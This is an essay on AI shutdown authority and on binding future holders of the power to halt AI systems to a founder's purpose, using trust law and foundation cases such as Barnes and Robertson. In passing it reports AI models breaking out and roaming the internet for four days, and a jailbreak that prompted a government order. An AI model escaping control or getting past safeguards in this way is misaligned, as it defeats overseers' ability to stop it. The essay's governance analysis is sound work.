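# Binding future holders of AI shutdown authority to an original purpose

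## The power to halt an AI system and the problem of passing it on

Shutdown authority is the recognised right to order a halt to an AI system's training, release or operation. A company can give this right to a committee of its board, a legislature can give it to a minister or an agency, and the parties to a private agreement can give it to a trust. The holder is whoever has the right at a given time. The founder is whoever created the arrangement, and the original purpose is the founder's reason for granting the right, as written in the founding document.

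Founders retire and die, and shutdown authority passes to new holders. People who never met the founder may have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether to stop a system that nobody had imagined when the founder wrote down the authority's purpose. Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because people who leave money to a hospital or paintings to a town also want strangers to respect their reasons. Most of the resulting law concerns money, land and art, so applying it to AI largely means reasoning by analogy.

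### Ability, right and judgement

People use the word "shutdown" for three different things: the technical ability to stop a system, the legal right to order the stop, and the judgement that the system should stop. Each can exist without the others. An engineer with access to the servers can stop the system but has no right to do so on their own initiative. A minister may have the right to order a stop but not know which data centre to contact. An outside researcher may judge correctly that a model is dangerous but have neither the ability nor the right to stop it.

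American lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" for AI, but Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that the proposals leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. At least one bill does separate the ability to shut a system down from the authority to order it. As described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would separately empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to order these measures.

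*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. The proposal deliberately does not require the builders to commit to an immediate halt or agree about the risks, which makes a coalition easier to assemble. But the switch could then be built without an agreed reason for using it, and later holders would have to supply one. According to the agenda, the switch carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, which careful design and multilateral enforcement might reduce.

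*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that people can intervene in an AI system at many levels, from the chips to the network, and that the intervention at each level can be broad or narrow. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Each level has an "intervention owner" who controls the mechanism and may not be the system's developer. Whoever issues an order therefore needs to know where the problem originates, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls the mechanism for doing so, and how to check that it worked.

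The three layers separated publicly in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's likely legal basis, export control law, at least plausible on its face. The ability to cut off access lay with Anthropic, which could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

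Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply, but disagreed that one narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it exercised through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic chose to work with the government instead of going to court, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

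### What can be halted, and who can hold the right

A holder might halt training (the computation that produces a model), release (when outsiders first get access) or a running service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses a slightly different division into training, post-training (further training of an existing model) and inference (running the model).

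The stage matters because a halt that comes too late may achieve nothing. Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training it no longer helps, and the authorities have to restrict its use. Barnett and colleagues warn that control may be impossible once copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, have spread. They also judge that most plans for a halt rely on some tools that are far from ready, and urge governments to build the infrastructure before they need it. A founder can therefore grant a valid right to order a halt, but later holders may have no means to carry it out.

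Boards, trusts and governments all have some form of this right, or influence over it, in late 2026:

- A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt the release of a model even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, so its influence over a halt runs through the people it chooses.
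- Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
- The US government, as the June order showed, can use export controls to much the same effect.
- California's governor has called for an expert panel to develop safety measures and wants a kill switch among them, according to Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

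Having the right to halt an AI system does not ensure that anybody obeys. Operators can refuse or stall, and the system may already be acting outside its developer's control. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) recounts an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for open-source AI, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An order to stop would have been useless until somebody noticed what the models were doing and had a way to carry out the order. Engineers have to make systems controllable, and regulators have to make operators obey. The legal devices for preserving a founder's purpose bind only the people who hold the right to halt the system.

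### Founders, trustees and beneficiaries

Most of these devices come from the law of trusts. A founder (in legal terms, the settlor) hands property or a power to a trustee, who becomes its legal holder but must use it as the terms of the trust require. The terms usually name beneficiaries, the people whose interests the trustee must serve. Suppose a mother (the founder) leaves a house to a friend (the trustee) to look after for her son (the beneficiary) until he turns twenty-one. The friend legally owns the house but may not sell it and keep the money. If the friend does, the son has a motive to complain and the right to go to court.

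A charity is an organisation or trust whose purposes the law accepts as benefiting the public, such as relieving poverty or advancing education. No single person is in the son's position, so in the United States the state attorney general, a public law officer, oversees the charity. Fortune, covering OpenAI's plans to restructure, described California's attorney general as overseeing charities so that their assets serve their original charitable purposes. Delaware's attorney general has a similar role, representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice identified those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

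A beneficiary of that size cannot read the accounts or hire a lawyer. Shutdown authority has a similar weakness. A justified halt protects everybody a little, but most people will never know that it did. The customers, employees and investors who lose by a halt hear about it the same day and can telephone the holder. Holders should therefore expect most of the pressure to be against halting, whatever the founding document requires.

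### Why succession is a separate problem

A founder who still holds the power to halt an AI system can remember what it was for, but a successor has to rely on a written statement of purpose. That statement preserves little of the founder's reasoning, such as the cases the founder had in mind, the test results that caused alarm, and the arguments with colleagues about what would be going too far. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, benefits all of humanity, including through its "safe development and distribution". An honest successor could stress "safe" and hold a model back, or stress "distribution" and release it.

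Long disuse makes this worse. The trustees of a scholarship fund make awards every year, which outsiders can compare with the founder's wishes. A holder of shutdown authority may rightly do nothing for ten years, during which a watchful committee and a negligent one look alike from outside. When there is finally reason to use the power, the people who hold it may never have seen it used and may have no earlier decision to guide them.

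A halt can also outlast the people who first hold authority over it. The moratorium proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* might last for decades and would end only when researchers had solved the technical problems of making powerful AI safe. A successor would probably have to decide whether they had, under great pressure to say yes.

The Commerce Department's June order covered two named models and left every other Anthropic model running. The department can be that specific because it can write another order as systems change. A founder can write only one document, or a few, and cannot list models that do not exist yet.

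Some founders have started to plan for their own absence. KSL reported that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public provides for the time after most of the co-founders have gone, and for the possibility that the trust's special shares pass to someone not bound by the company's mission.

### Drift, capture and the two errors

Holders of shutdown authority can depart from its original purpose gradually, without any outsider taking control (drift), or because a party whose interests differ from that purpose gains control of them (capture). In either case, they can fail to halt a system when the purpose requires it, or halt one for some other reason, such as commercial or political advantage.

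The founders of a company committee might empower it to stop any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each year's model does slightly worse on the relevant test than the last, but the committee approves it because nothing terrible has happened. In the eighth year, it approves a model that the founders would have stopped without discussion. The committee has drifted towards the first error without anyone acting dishonestly. It could also drift towards the second. After earning praise for one justified halt, it might start holding back models that could merely embarrass the company, because it has come to see stopping models as its purpose.

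Now suppose the company's largest investor gains control over appointments to the committee, while the wording of the founding document never changes. The investor picks members it can rely on not to halt anything before a share sale, so the committee commits the first error through capture. If the investor later buys a bigger stake in a competitor, the same members might find safety reasons to delay a launch, which is the second error.

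A precaution against one error tends to make the other more likely. If any single member can order a halt, a warranted halt is unlikely to fail for lack of votes, but one member who has a grudge or is being paid can stop a product. Requiring a large quorum, the number of holders who must agree before they can use the power, has the opposite effect. The harms are also unequal. Anthropic's customers had Fable 5 back within three weeks, whereas a dangerous model whose weights have spread may never come back under control. This favours leaning towards halting, but only up to a point, because using the power for advantage erodes the public trust its holders will need when the danger is real.

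The June order may be a current example of the second error, but the two sides dispute this, and Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, the Commerce Secretary wrote of having worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

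The order also stretched the law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that it applied rules about transferring sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. Officials can stretch a power this way out of sincere alarm as easily as out of spite, and keeping cyber weapons from foreign adversaries is clearly a proper purpose of export controls. The public evidence does not settle which motive was behind the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". Without a stated standard, outsiders have little way to tell a mistaken judgement from a pretext.

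## How foundations have departed from their founders' purposes

AI shutdown powers are so new that hardly any holder has inherited one from a founder who has died. Charitable foundations have a much longer record of succession. A foundation holds money or property for a purpose that its founder wrote down, and a board of trustees runs it. When trustees leave, the board picks replacements or accepts them from an outside body the founder named. In some well-documented cases, boards have acted against the wishes of the founder or the founder's family.

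### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from Argyrol, an antiseptic, and spent much of it on modern paintings. He left 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes, 60 Matisses and 44 Picassos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). In December 1922 he set up a foundation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to promote "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". Its charter made it a school, and Barnes admitted visitors only when he chose to.

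Under the trust document, known as the indenture, after Barnes's death nobody was to add to the collection or put up new buildings, and the paintings were to stay "in exactly the places they are", according to *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, a law journal article on the case (Goldman, 2005). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the indenture also barred the trustees from selling or lending pictures, and set rules for opening hours, investments and board appointments.

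Barnes also planned his succession with some care. He first split the right to nominate trustees between the University of Pennsylvania and the Pennsylvania Academy of the Fine Arts. After falling out with the university, he gave the nominations for four of the five seats to Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, in 1950, as The EDU Ledger's *A Battle of Wills* recounts. He died in a car accident the following year.

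Barnes's instructions mostly held for the next four decades. The main exception came in 1961, when the gallery opened to a limited number of visitors after the state attorney general argued in court that a tax-exempt charity could not shut the public out. Lincoln gained control of the board only in 1988, when Violette de Mazia, who had worked with Barnes, died (Fleeson, 1988, *Lincoln U. to control $1 billion art collection*). In March 1991 the trustees petitioned to amend the indenture, which began the litigation, according to Judge Kelly's opinion *In Re Barnes Foundation* (1996). The dates suggest that the restrictions lasted as long as somebody who had known Barnes was there to defend them, but a shortage of money would explain the petition just as well.

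The foundation was short of money. It got the court's permission to send 83 paintings on a world tour, which raised about $16 million between 1993 and 1995, and then spent heavily on a lawsuit accusing its neighbours and the township of racial discrimination over parking and zoning rules. Goldman attributes the loss of the endowment to constant litigation and to Barnes's own investment restrictions, which therefore helped make the rest of his plan unaffordable.

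In 2002 three larger charities, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation, offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to central Philadelphia, the board grew from five members to fifteen, and the trustees got other parts of the indenture loosened. The trustees asked the court for all of these changes on 24 September that year. Goldman points out that the charities' conditions created much of the legal case for the move. If the charities had offered the same money without conditions, the trustees would probably not have asked to relocate, and a judge would almost certainly have refused if they had, because the foundation could have survived where it was.

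Lincoln University said the petition had surprised it, although it had nominated most of the board that filed it. It had the right to choose trustees but evidently did not control what they did afterwards. The judge allowed Lincoln to fight the petition at trial, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lincoln University May Fight for Control of Valuable Art, Judge Says*. For about a year, Lincoln was the only opponent with both a legal right to object and a strong reason to do so.

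In the autumn of 2003, Lincoln University gave way and accepted five of the fifteen seats, which cut its share of the nominations from 80% to 33%. Hamilton's *Lincoln University, Barnes Foundation Settle Differences* describes the meeting. Governor Ed Rendell, who wanted the move, had already pledged the university $30 million over three years. He told its trustees that he would seek another $50 million for new buildings however they voted, and that he would help with the university's $100 million fundraising campaign. The attorney general, who also supported the move, then joined the trustees in a closed session. Nobody could speak against the deal in the public part of the meeting.

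Judge Stanley Ott of the Montgomery County Orphans' Court ruled in two stages. On 29 January 2004 he approved the larger board under the doctrine of deviation, which lets a court change how a trust is run while keeping its purpose. He considered the size of the board an administrative matter. That view is hard to reconcile with the care Barnes took over who would fill the seats. A founder of an AI committee might conclude that its membership rules need as much protection as its statement of purpose.

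Ott wanted more evidence before he would allow the move itself. He also criticised the attorney general, who alone had the authority to demand information about alternatives but whose office had "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation". That left three of the foundation's art students to argue the other side. They had no right to appeal, and they and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation's side spent at least $1.5 million.

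On 13 December 2004 Ott allowed the foundation to move its gallery to Philadelphia. He found that selling land and stored art would not rescue the foundation, and that the plan was the least drastic change that would. He had doubts about the fundraising targets, and recalled that the foundation had recently insisted it would never try to make such a move.

Opponents then tried to reopen the case. A group called Friends of the Barnes discovered that in 2002 the state had budgeted $100 million for a Barnes building in Philadelphia, while the foundation was still telling the court that it was trying to stay in Lower Merion. Montgomery County offered $50 million to buy the site and lease it back. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reported that Ott dismissed both challenges in May 2008 without ruling on their merits, because neither party had standing,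 the legal right to bring the case. The Friends had "no interest beyond that of the general public".

The Friends returned to court in 2011, citing statements by the former attorney general in a documentary that they took as proof he had helped to engineer the move. Ott again ruled that they lacked standing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Effort to stop Barnes collection move quashed by court* (2011). He also called their attempt frivolous and found "no basis for finding fault" with the attorney general's actions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011), though he had criticised the same office seven years earlier. He later ordered the opponents and their lawyers to pay $40,000 of the foundation's legal costs, according to the Associated Press (2012). That order could deter people from objecting to later changes.

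The new gallery opened in May 2012. In July 2023 the court relaxed the indenture again and let the foundation lend up to 20 paintings at a time, usually for no more than twelve months. The foundation had quietly pursued this change for a year or more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

The result has a good deal in its favor. More than a million people visited in the first few years after the move, almost three times as many as in the last five years at the old site, according to NBC Philadelphia. The fundraising that worried Ott has gone reasonably well. The Barnes Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records over $82 million in new commitments towards a goal of $100 million. The paintings hang in the arrangements that Barnes designed, and Goldman thinks a court could fairly read "exactly the places" to mean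 their positions relative to one another. Barnes had also provided that if the trust became impossible to run, the collection should go to an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs.

Attendance is an awkward measure of the Barnes Foundation's loyalty to Albert Barnes, who turned visitors away with a preprinted card, though it does count towards "the appreciation of the fine arts", a purpose he also wrote down. Goldman admits he wanted the foundation to move, partly because the new site was an eighth of a mile from his apartment. He still concluded that Pennsylvania's courts were applying the law on deviation from a trust's terms far more permissively than its wording allowed, and his support for the move makes that conclusion more credible.

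The Barnes case had several causes. The founder's rules drained the endowment, rescuers with their own priorities offered money on conditions, and enlarging the board reduced the influence of the one outside body Barnes had trusted. The official who should have tested the plan supported it. Those who objected either had too little money to fight on equal terms or had no right to be heard.

### Robertson v. Princeton

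Marie Robertson, heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave Princeton University $35 million in 1961. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*, the money went into a separate Robertson Foundation to fund graduate training for public servants at the university's Woodrow Wilson School. Unlike Barnes's arrangement, this one let the donor's family appoint some members of the board. Three of the family's appointees were among the descendants who sued Princeton in July 2002, according to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008).

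The Robertson family argued that the school had not honoured the vision behind the gift, according to press reports summarised in Blank Rome's *Princeton–Robertson Case Teaches Lessons to University Development Officers*. The university said in *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008) that the suit arose from a dispute over who should manage the foundation's investments. William Robertson had opposed the other two members of the investment committee, who wanted to hire PRINCO, Princeton's own investment company. The university accused the family of trying to seize the money and spend it on something else.

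PRINCO took over in 2004, and the fund grew from $561 million to more than $900 million by June 2008. This growth vindicated the committee's choice of manager but had no bearing on the family's main complaint, that the school trained too few public servants. The school and the donor's children could also disagree about which graduates counted as public servants, because "public service" might or might not include a job at a development charity or a consultancy that advises ministries.

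The parties settled in December 2008, before trial. They agreed to dissolve the Robertson Foundation and transfer its assets to a new fund with the same purpose, controlled by Princeton alone. In return, the university would pay about $40 million over three years to reimburse the family's legal fees, and $50 million between 2012 and 2018 to a new charity that the family was creating. Interest would add roughly $10 million, according to The Daily Princetonian (2008). The family's legal fees alone exceeded the original gift, unadjusted for inflation. By then the financial crisis had shrunk the foundation's assets. The family estimated them at about $600 million, but a Princeton spokeswoman said that was too low by well over $100 million.

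Each side could present the settlement as loyal to Marie Robertson. Durkee, Princeton's vice president and secretary, wrote that the bulk of her gift was now safe from attempts to divert it. The family's charity, the Robertson Foundation for Government, has the same charter as the old foundation and no connection with Princeton, according to The NonProfit Times' *Princeton, Foundation Settle Donor Intent Case*. No court ruled on which side had understood the gift's purpose correctly, so the case is not a proven departure from it.

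The settlement ended the family's oversight, because its seats on the board disappeared along with the foundation. The family had used those seats to challenge the university for six years. In *Why the University settled*, a letter by Princeton's president, Tilghman (2008) put the dissolution and the transfer of the assets first among the university's reasons for settling. A founder who relies on relatives or allies to police later holders runs the risk that they will accept a settlement that ends their oversight, even when they are well funded and sincere.

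### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, created the Ford Foundation in 1936. Its stated purpose was "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", as Automotive History's *May 8, 1956* quotes it. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, joined the board in 1943 and later chaired it.

In the 1950s Henry Ford II voluntarily gave a majority of the seats on the Ford Foundation's board to people from outside the Ford family, according to the Capital Research Center, an advocacy group highly critical of the foundation's later direction. He gave up the chairmanship on 8 May 1956 but stayed on as a trustee for another twenty years, by the end of which he was the only Ford on a board of fourteen.

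Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation in a letter dated 11 December 1976. He told the chairman, Alexander Heard, that he took pride in the foundation but had also found it a cause of "frustration and sometimes plain irritation", as Time reported. In the best-known passage, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and said it was hard to see any recognition of this in its work. The longer extract in Jane Takes On History's *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation* (2024) shows that he found even less understanding of this at the universities and other institutions that received its grants. Newspapers concentrated on the complaint about capitalism, but Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* points out that he had several others, some of which resemble recent criticism of overbearing philanthropy.

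The Ford Foundation's written purpose was scientific, educational and charitable. It did not mention capitalism, Detroit or the Ford Motor Company, so a grant to a critic of free enterprise could fit it as well as any other grant. Jane Takes On History says the foundation had "gone rogue", but it had not departed from its written purpose. Henry Ford II was comparing the foundation's work with a purpose that nobody had written down.

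Broad wording and the family's decision to hand over control were enough to produce this result. If the foundation departed from its purpose at all, it did so by drift, without any outsider taking over the board. A court would have had nothing to enforce.

The Ford Foundation later moved part of the way back toward the Ford family. Fortune's *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their decades-long estrangement* (2024) puts the foundation's investment in Detroit, the surrounding communities and other Ford family institutions at nearly $380 million over about a decade, and reports that Henry Ford III became a trustee in 2019. The article also appears on the foundation's own website and gives the reconciled parties' view of events. Still, the trustees chose to reconcile without a court order. The same freedom that had allowed one generation of trustees to move away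 from the family allowed a later one to come back. A holder of shutdown authority who wrongly lets a dangerous model out may not have the decades that a foundation has to correct itself.

### Foundations that own companies

Better statistics on long-lived arrangements come from Denmark, where many founders have left a controlling stake in their company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main goal is usually to preserve the business. The transfer is irrevocable. According to the law firm Horten, a Danish foundation has no owners, and its purpose is very difficult to change unless it can no longer be achieved. The United States discourages this structure by imposing heavy fines on foundations that hold 20% or more of a business.

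Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with other limited companies, of which their data held about 50,000 in any given year. The raw differences were large:

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Of those alive at 30, share gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
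| Closed, merged or taken over during the study | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |

After the researchers adjusted for company size, profitability and industry, foundation owners still kept steadier stakes, and executives at their companies still left less often. But the foundations were not simply passive, since managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned company than a family-owned one after a loss-making year, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss relatives. The study found no significant difference between foundation and family ownership in closures or takeovers.

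The survival figures overstate how much foundation ownership helps companies last. A founder typically donates a company that has already done well, often about thirty years after starting it, so businesses that failed early never became foundation-owned. Comparing survival between ages 30 and 60 removes part of this bias, but some companies pass to a foundation at 45 or 50 and had to survive until then to be counted as foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge such selection effects and add that cause and effect may run the other way, with founders who already think long-term choosing foundation ownership.

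The researchers also had funding from nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. They disclosed this in a working draft of the study (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), which said the funding came with a guarantee of scientific freedom. The numbers come from mandatory company filings, so the funding is no reason to dismiss them, but a replication with other funding would be welcome.

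Earlier work on profits had similar results. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, examined the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than those with private or dispersed owners. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review covering Scandinavia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable, but warns that it depends on a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". Denmark has unusually little corruption, so a founder elsewhere could copy a Danish foundation's charter without getting the same results.

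Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was, within limits, further removed from the company's managers. They suggest that distance makes board members look at the business as outside owners would. The data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012).

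None of these studies directly measured loyalty to a founder's purpose. Survival is a fair substitute where the purpose was to keep the company going, and in those cases the Danish record is encouraging. It suggests that a written commitment backed by law can keep control stable for generations. Applying this to AI requires a weak inference that the studies do not make. The trustees of an industrial foundation serve its purpose by keeping the company healthy, which the managers, staff and tax authorities also want. Holders of shutdown authority may have to stop the company's most profitable product while all of these people object.

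### What a handful of cases can prove

Nobody appears to have measured how often foundations drift from their founders' purposes. The United States had nearly 39,000 foundations in 1995, but a list of the commonly cited cases would fit on one page. Disputes become famous when a lot of money or art is at stake and somebody can afford to fight over it. A foundation that has faithfully awarded nursing scholarships since 1930 doesn't attract lawsuits or documentaries, so the famous cases could make drift look far more common than it is.

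These cases could also make departures from founders' purposes look rarer than they are. Goldman describes a built-in bias in how courts hear requests to change a trust. The trustees appear on the dead founder's behalf, few other people have the right to speak, and attorneys general do not always take their role seriously, so most requests meet no real opposition. If the Barnes collection had been worth $5 million instead of several billion, the trustees might have moved it without anybody outside the township noticing. Some boards never go to court because their purpose is as loose as the Ford Foundation's and they don't need permission.

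Researchers could estimate a base rate of departures by comparing the founding documents and recent spending of a random sample of old foundations. The work would be slow, and the Robertson case suggests that researchers would often disagree about what counts as a departure. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a planned international database that matches foundation-owned companies with comparable ones. The database should improve the evidence on governance and business results, but it will not cover charities that own no company.

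Until somebody does this work, the cases show how a purpose can fail but give almost no evidence of how often that happens. Courts also sometimes enforce a donor's terms. In the Buck Trust case, a donor had left money for use in wealthy Marin County, and in 1986 a California judge refused to let the trustees spend it elsewhere. The Barnes and Ford cases therefore do not prove that later holders of an AI shutdown power will probably betray its founders.

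### Whether departure is a failure

Some lawyers and philanthropists think trustees should carry out a donor's instructions even when these have become inconvenient. An opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005), warned that the Barnes decision could affect how donors chose to protect their intentions. Before the ruling, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* expressed concern that it would further erode donors' ability to create and protect a legacy. Ildiko DeAngelis, who directed the museum studies programme at George Washington University, asked the Inquirer whether the court had merely disregarded one donor's wishes and turned to other donors "with new promises". The new donors presumably expected a court to respect their conditions.

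Defenders of the trustees reply that the purpose survived and only the means changed. *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*, a response in the same newspaper, stressed that Ott had quoted the founding purpose on the first page of his January 2004 opinion and had never treated the foundation's mission as open to revision. Another argument rests on the public's stake in a charity, which pays no tax and can last for ever. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reasoned in 1960, when it considered the closed gallery, that paintings nobody may see "may as well not exist". The Barnes Foundation made the related argument in 2011 that the attorney general's duty was to stop a weak institution from closing or selling its art, not to defend every line of the founder's will.

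The two camps disagree mainly about how much of a founder's plan belongs to the purpose. If Barnes's purpose was art education, a building in central Philadelphia serves it well. If it was to teach a particular method to enrolled students, in a setting he had designed and beyond the reach of a city establishment he despised, the move ended it. His documents support both readings, because he stated the aim in a dozen words and then gave pages of instructions without indicating which he would have given up to save the others.

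The defenders are right that strict obedience can destroy an institution, and the Barnes endowment is a good example. Their position is weaker on who decides. In the Barnes case, the trustees who asked for looser rules would themselves work under them, the charities that offered the money had set the terms, and the public official who should have been sceptical had already taken a side. The board arguably reached the right answer anyway, but nobody with equal resources was there to show the judge if it had not.

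The argument from public benefit also applies poorly to AI. Philadelphians can visit the new gallery and judge whether the change was worth it. If later members of an AI safety committee decided that its founders had been too cautious and allowed more models to run, users would see the benefits immediately, but they would not see the added risk unless something went wrong.

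## Writing the purpose and the conditions for a halt

Albert Barnes wrote instructions so exact that they helped drain his foundation's endowment, while Edsel Ford's phrase "all for the public welfare" ruled out almost nothing. The founder of a shutdown authority has to choose a level of detail between these two. The founder also has to state when a holder may or must order a halt, a kind of provision that a scholarship fund hardly needs.

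### Rules and standards

Lawyers call an instruction a rule if it depends on a fact anyone can check, and a standard if it calls for judgement. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. For an AI system, a rule might require a halt if the system fails a named test, and a standard might require a halt if the system endangers the public.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice between the two largely as a matter of timing. The drafter of a rule works out its content before anybody acts, whereas a standard leaves most of that work to whoever applies it afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to use, and the extra work is worthwhile when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as speeding does. Judged by the work alone, a power that somebody may use once in twenty years should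 probably rest on a standard. But a standard also leaves the most important decision to a stranger, who may have to make it within hours.

Rules can go out of date quickly. In 1927 the US Supreme Court decided a case about a driver killed at a railway crossing, and said that a driver who could not otherwise be sure the track was clear must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, when cars and trains had hardly changed, the court limited this rule in a case about another crossing. Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless, because a train might arrive while the driver was returning to the car.

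Tests of AI models go out of date faster than that. In 2026 OpenAI ran its Astra model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. If a founder had written "halt if the model scores above 90% on ExploitBench", successors would have had a score that met the condition but might reflect memory as much as skill.

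A standard stays applicable for longer than a fixed rule, but later holders decide what it means. Judges gradually make a standard more specific through their published decisions, but a shutdown committee that has never ordered a halt has no such decisions to follow. Its idea of "dangerous" can also drift. The imagined committee approved a slightly worse model each year, which a fixed score would have prevented.

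### One power, two clauses

Suppose that four AI developers sign an agreement allowing a board of trustees to halt their models. Their immediate worry is Heron 3, which one of the four has built and which might help amateurs make biological weapons. They consider two clauses:

- Narrow clause: "The trustees must halt Heron 3 if it scores above 20% on version 2 of the Pathogen Test."
- Broad clause: "The trustees may halt any member's AI system if they reasonably believe that it endangers the public."

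A year later, Heron 4 replaces Heron 3. The narrow clause fails because it covers only Heron 3. Adding "and its successors" would help until the developer released a model under a different name. The broad clause covers Heron 4 as written.

Heron 4 then causes a new kind of harm. It can't help anyone make a pathogen, but it breaks into hospital computers while doing ordinary office tasks. The narrow clause fails again, and would fail even if it named Heron 4, because the model passes the test. The broad clause works, since disabling a hospital plainly endangers the public. The broad clause would help less if the harm were that millions of people had started asking Heron how to vote. Trustees could disagree about whether that was a danger or a matter for legislators, and the wording would support either view.

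Some years later, a trustee takes a paid position with Heron's developer and wants to halt Finch, a rival model from another of the four companies, just before its launch. This time the broad clause fails. Almost every powerful model has produced some worrying test result, so the trustee can make a respectable case to colleagues. The word "reasonably" gives Finch's developer an argument in court, but the launch date may pass before a judge rules. The narrow clause gives the trustee no power over Finch.

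The founders could add a recital, a statement of their reasons at the head of the document. They might write that they created the power because AI systems could soon cause mass deaths and no developer could stop alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Courts generally use recitals to settle unclear wording, not to override clear wording, so a recital would not fix the narrow clause, where "Heron 3" is clear. It would improve the broad clause by showing that attacks on hospitals are much closer to the founders' concern than advice on voting is.

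A recital would also help Finch's developer. In *Eclairs v JKX* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a company's power to suspend the votes of shareholders who had not properly answered questions about their shares. The directors had used it to influence the outcome of a shareholders' meeting, which the court held was improper because the power existed to obtain information. The judges had to infer that purpose from the surrounding rules, and a recital would have given them direct evidence of it. The case is a fairly close analogy for AI trustees, who could also use a valid power for the wrong reason.

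A list of forbidden grounds would help only with Finch. It might say that the trustees may not halt a system "in order to give anyone a commercial or political advantage". A trustee seeking such an advantage will cite safety, so the list must be backed by a duty to declare interests and give written reasons. The words "in order to" limit the ban to halts made for that purpose. Every halt helps some competitor, so a ban on halts that *have the effect* of helping one would let any developer challenge any halt.

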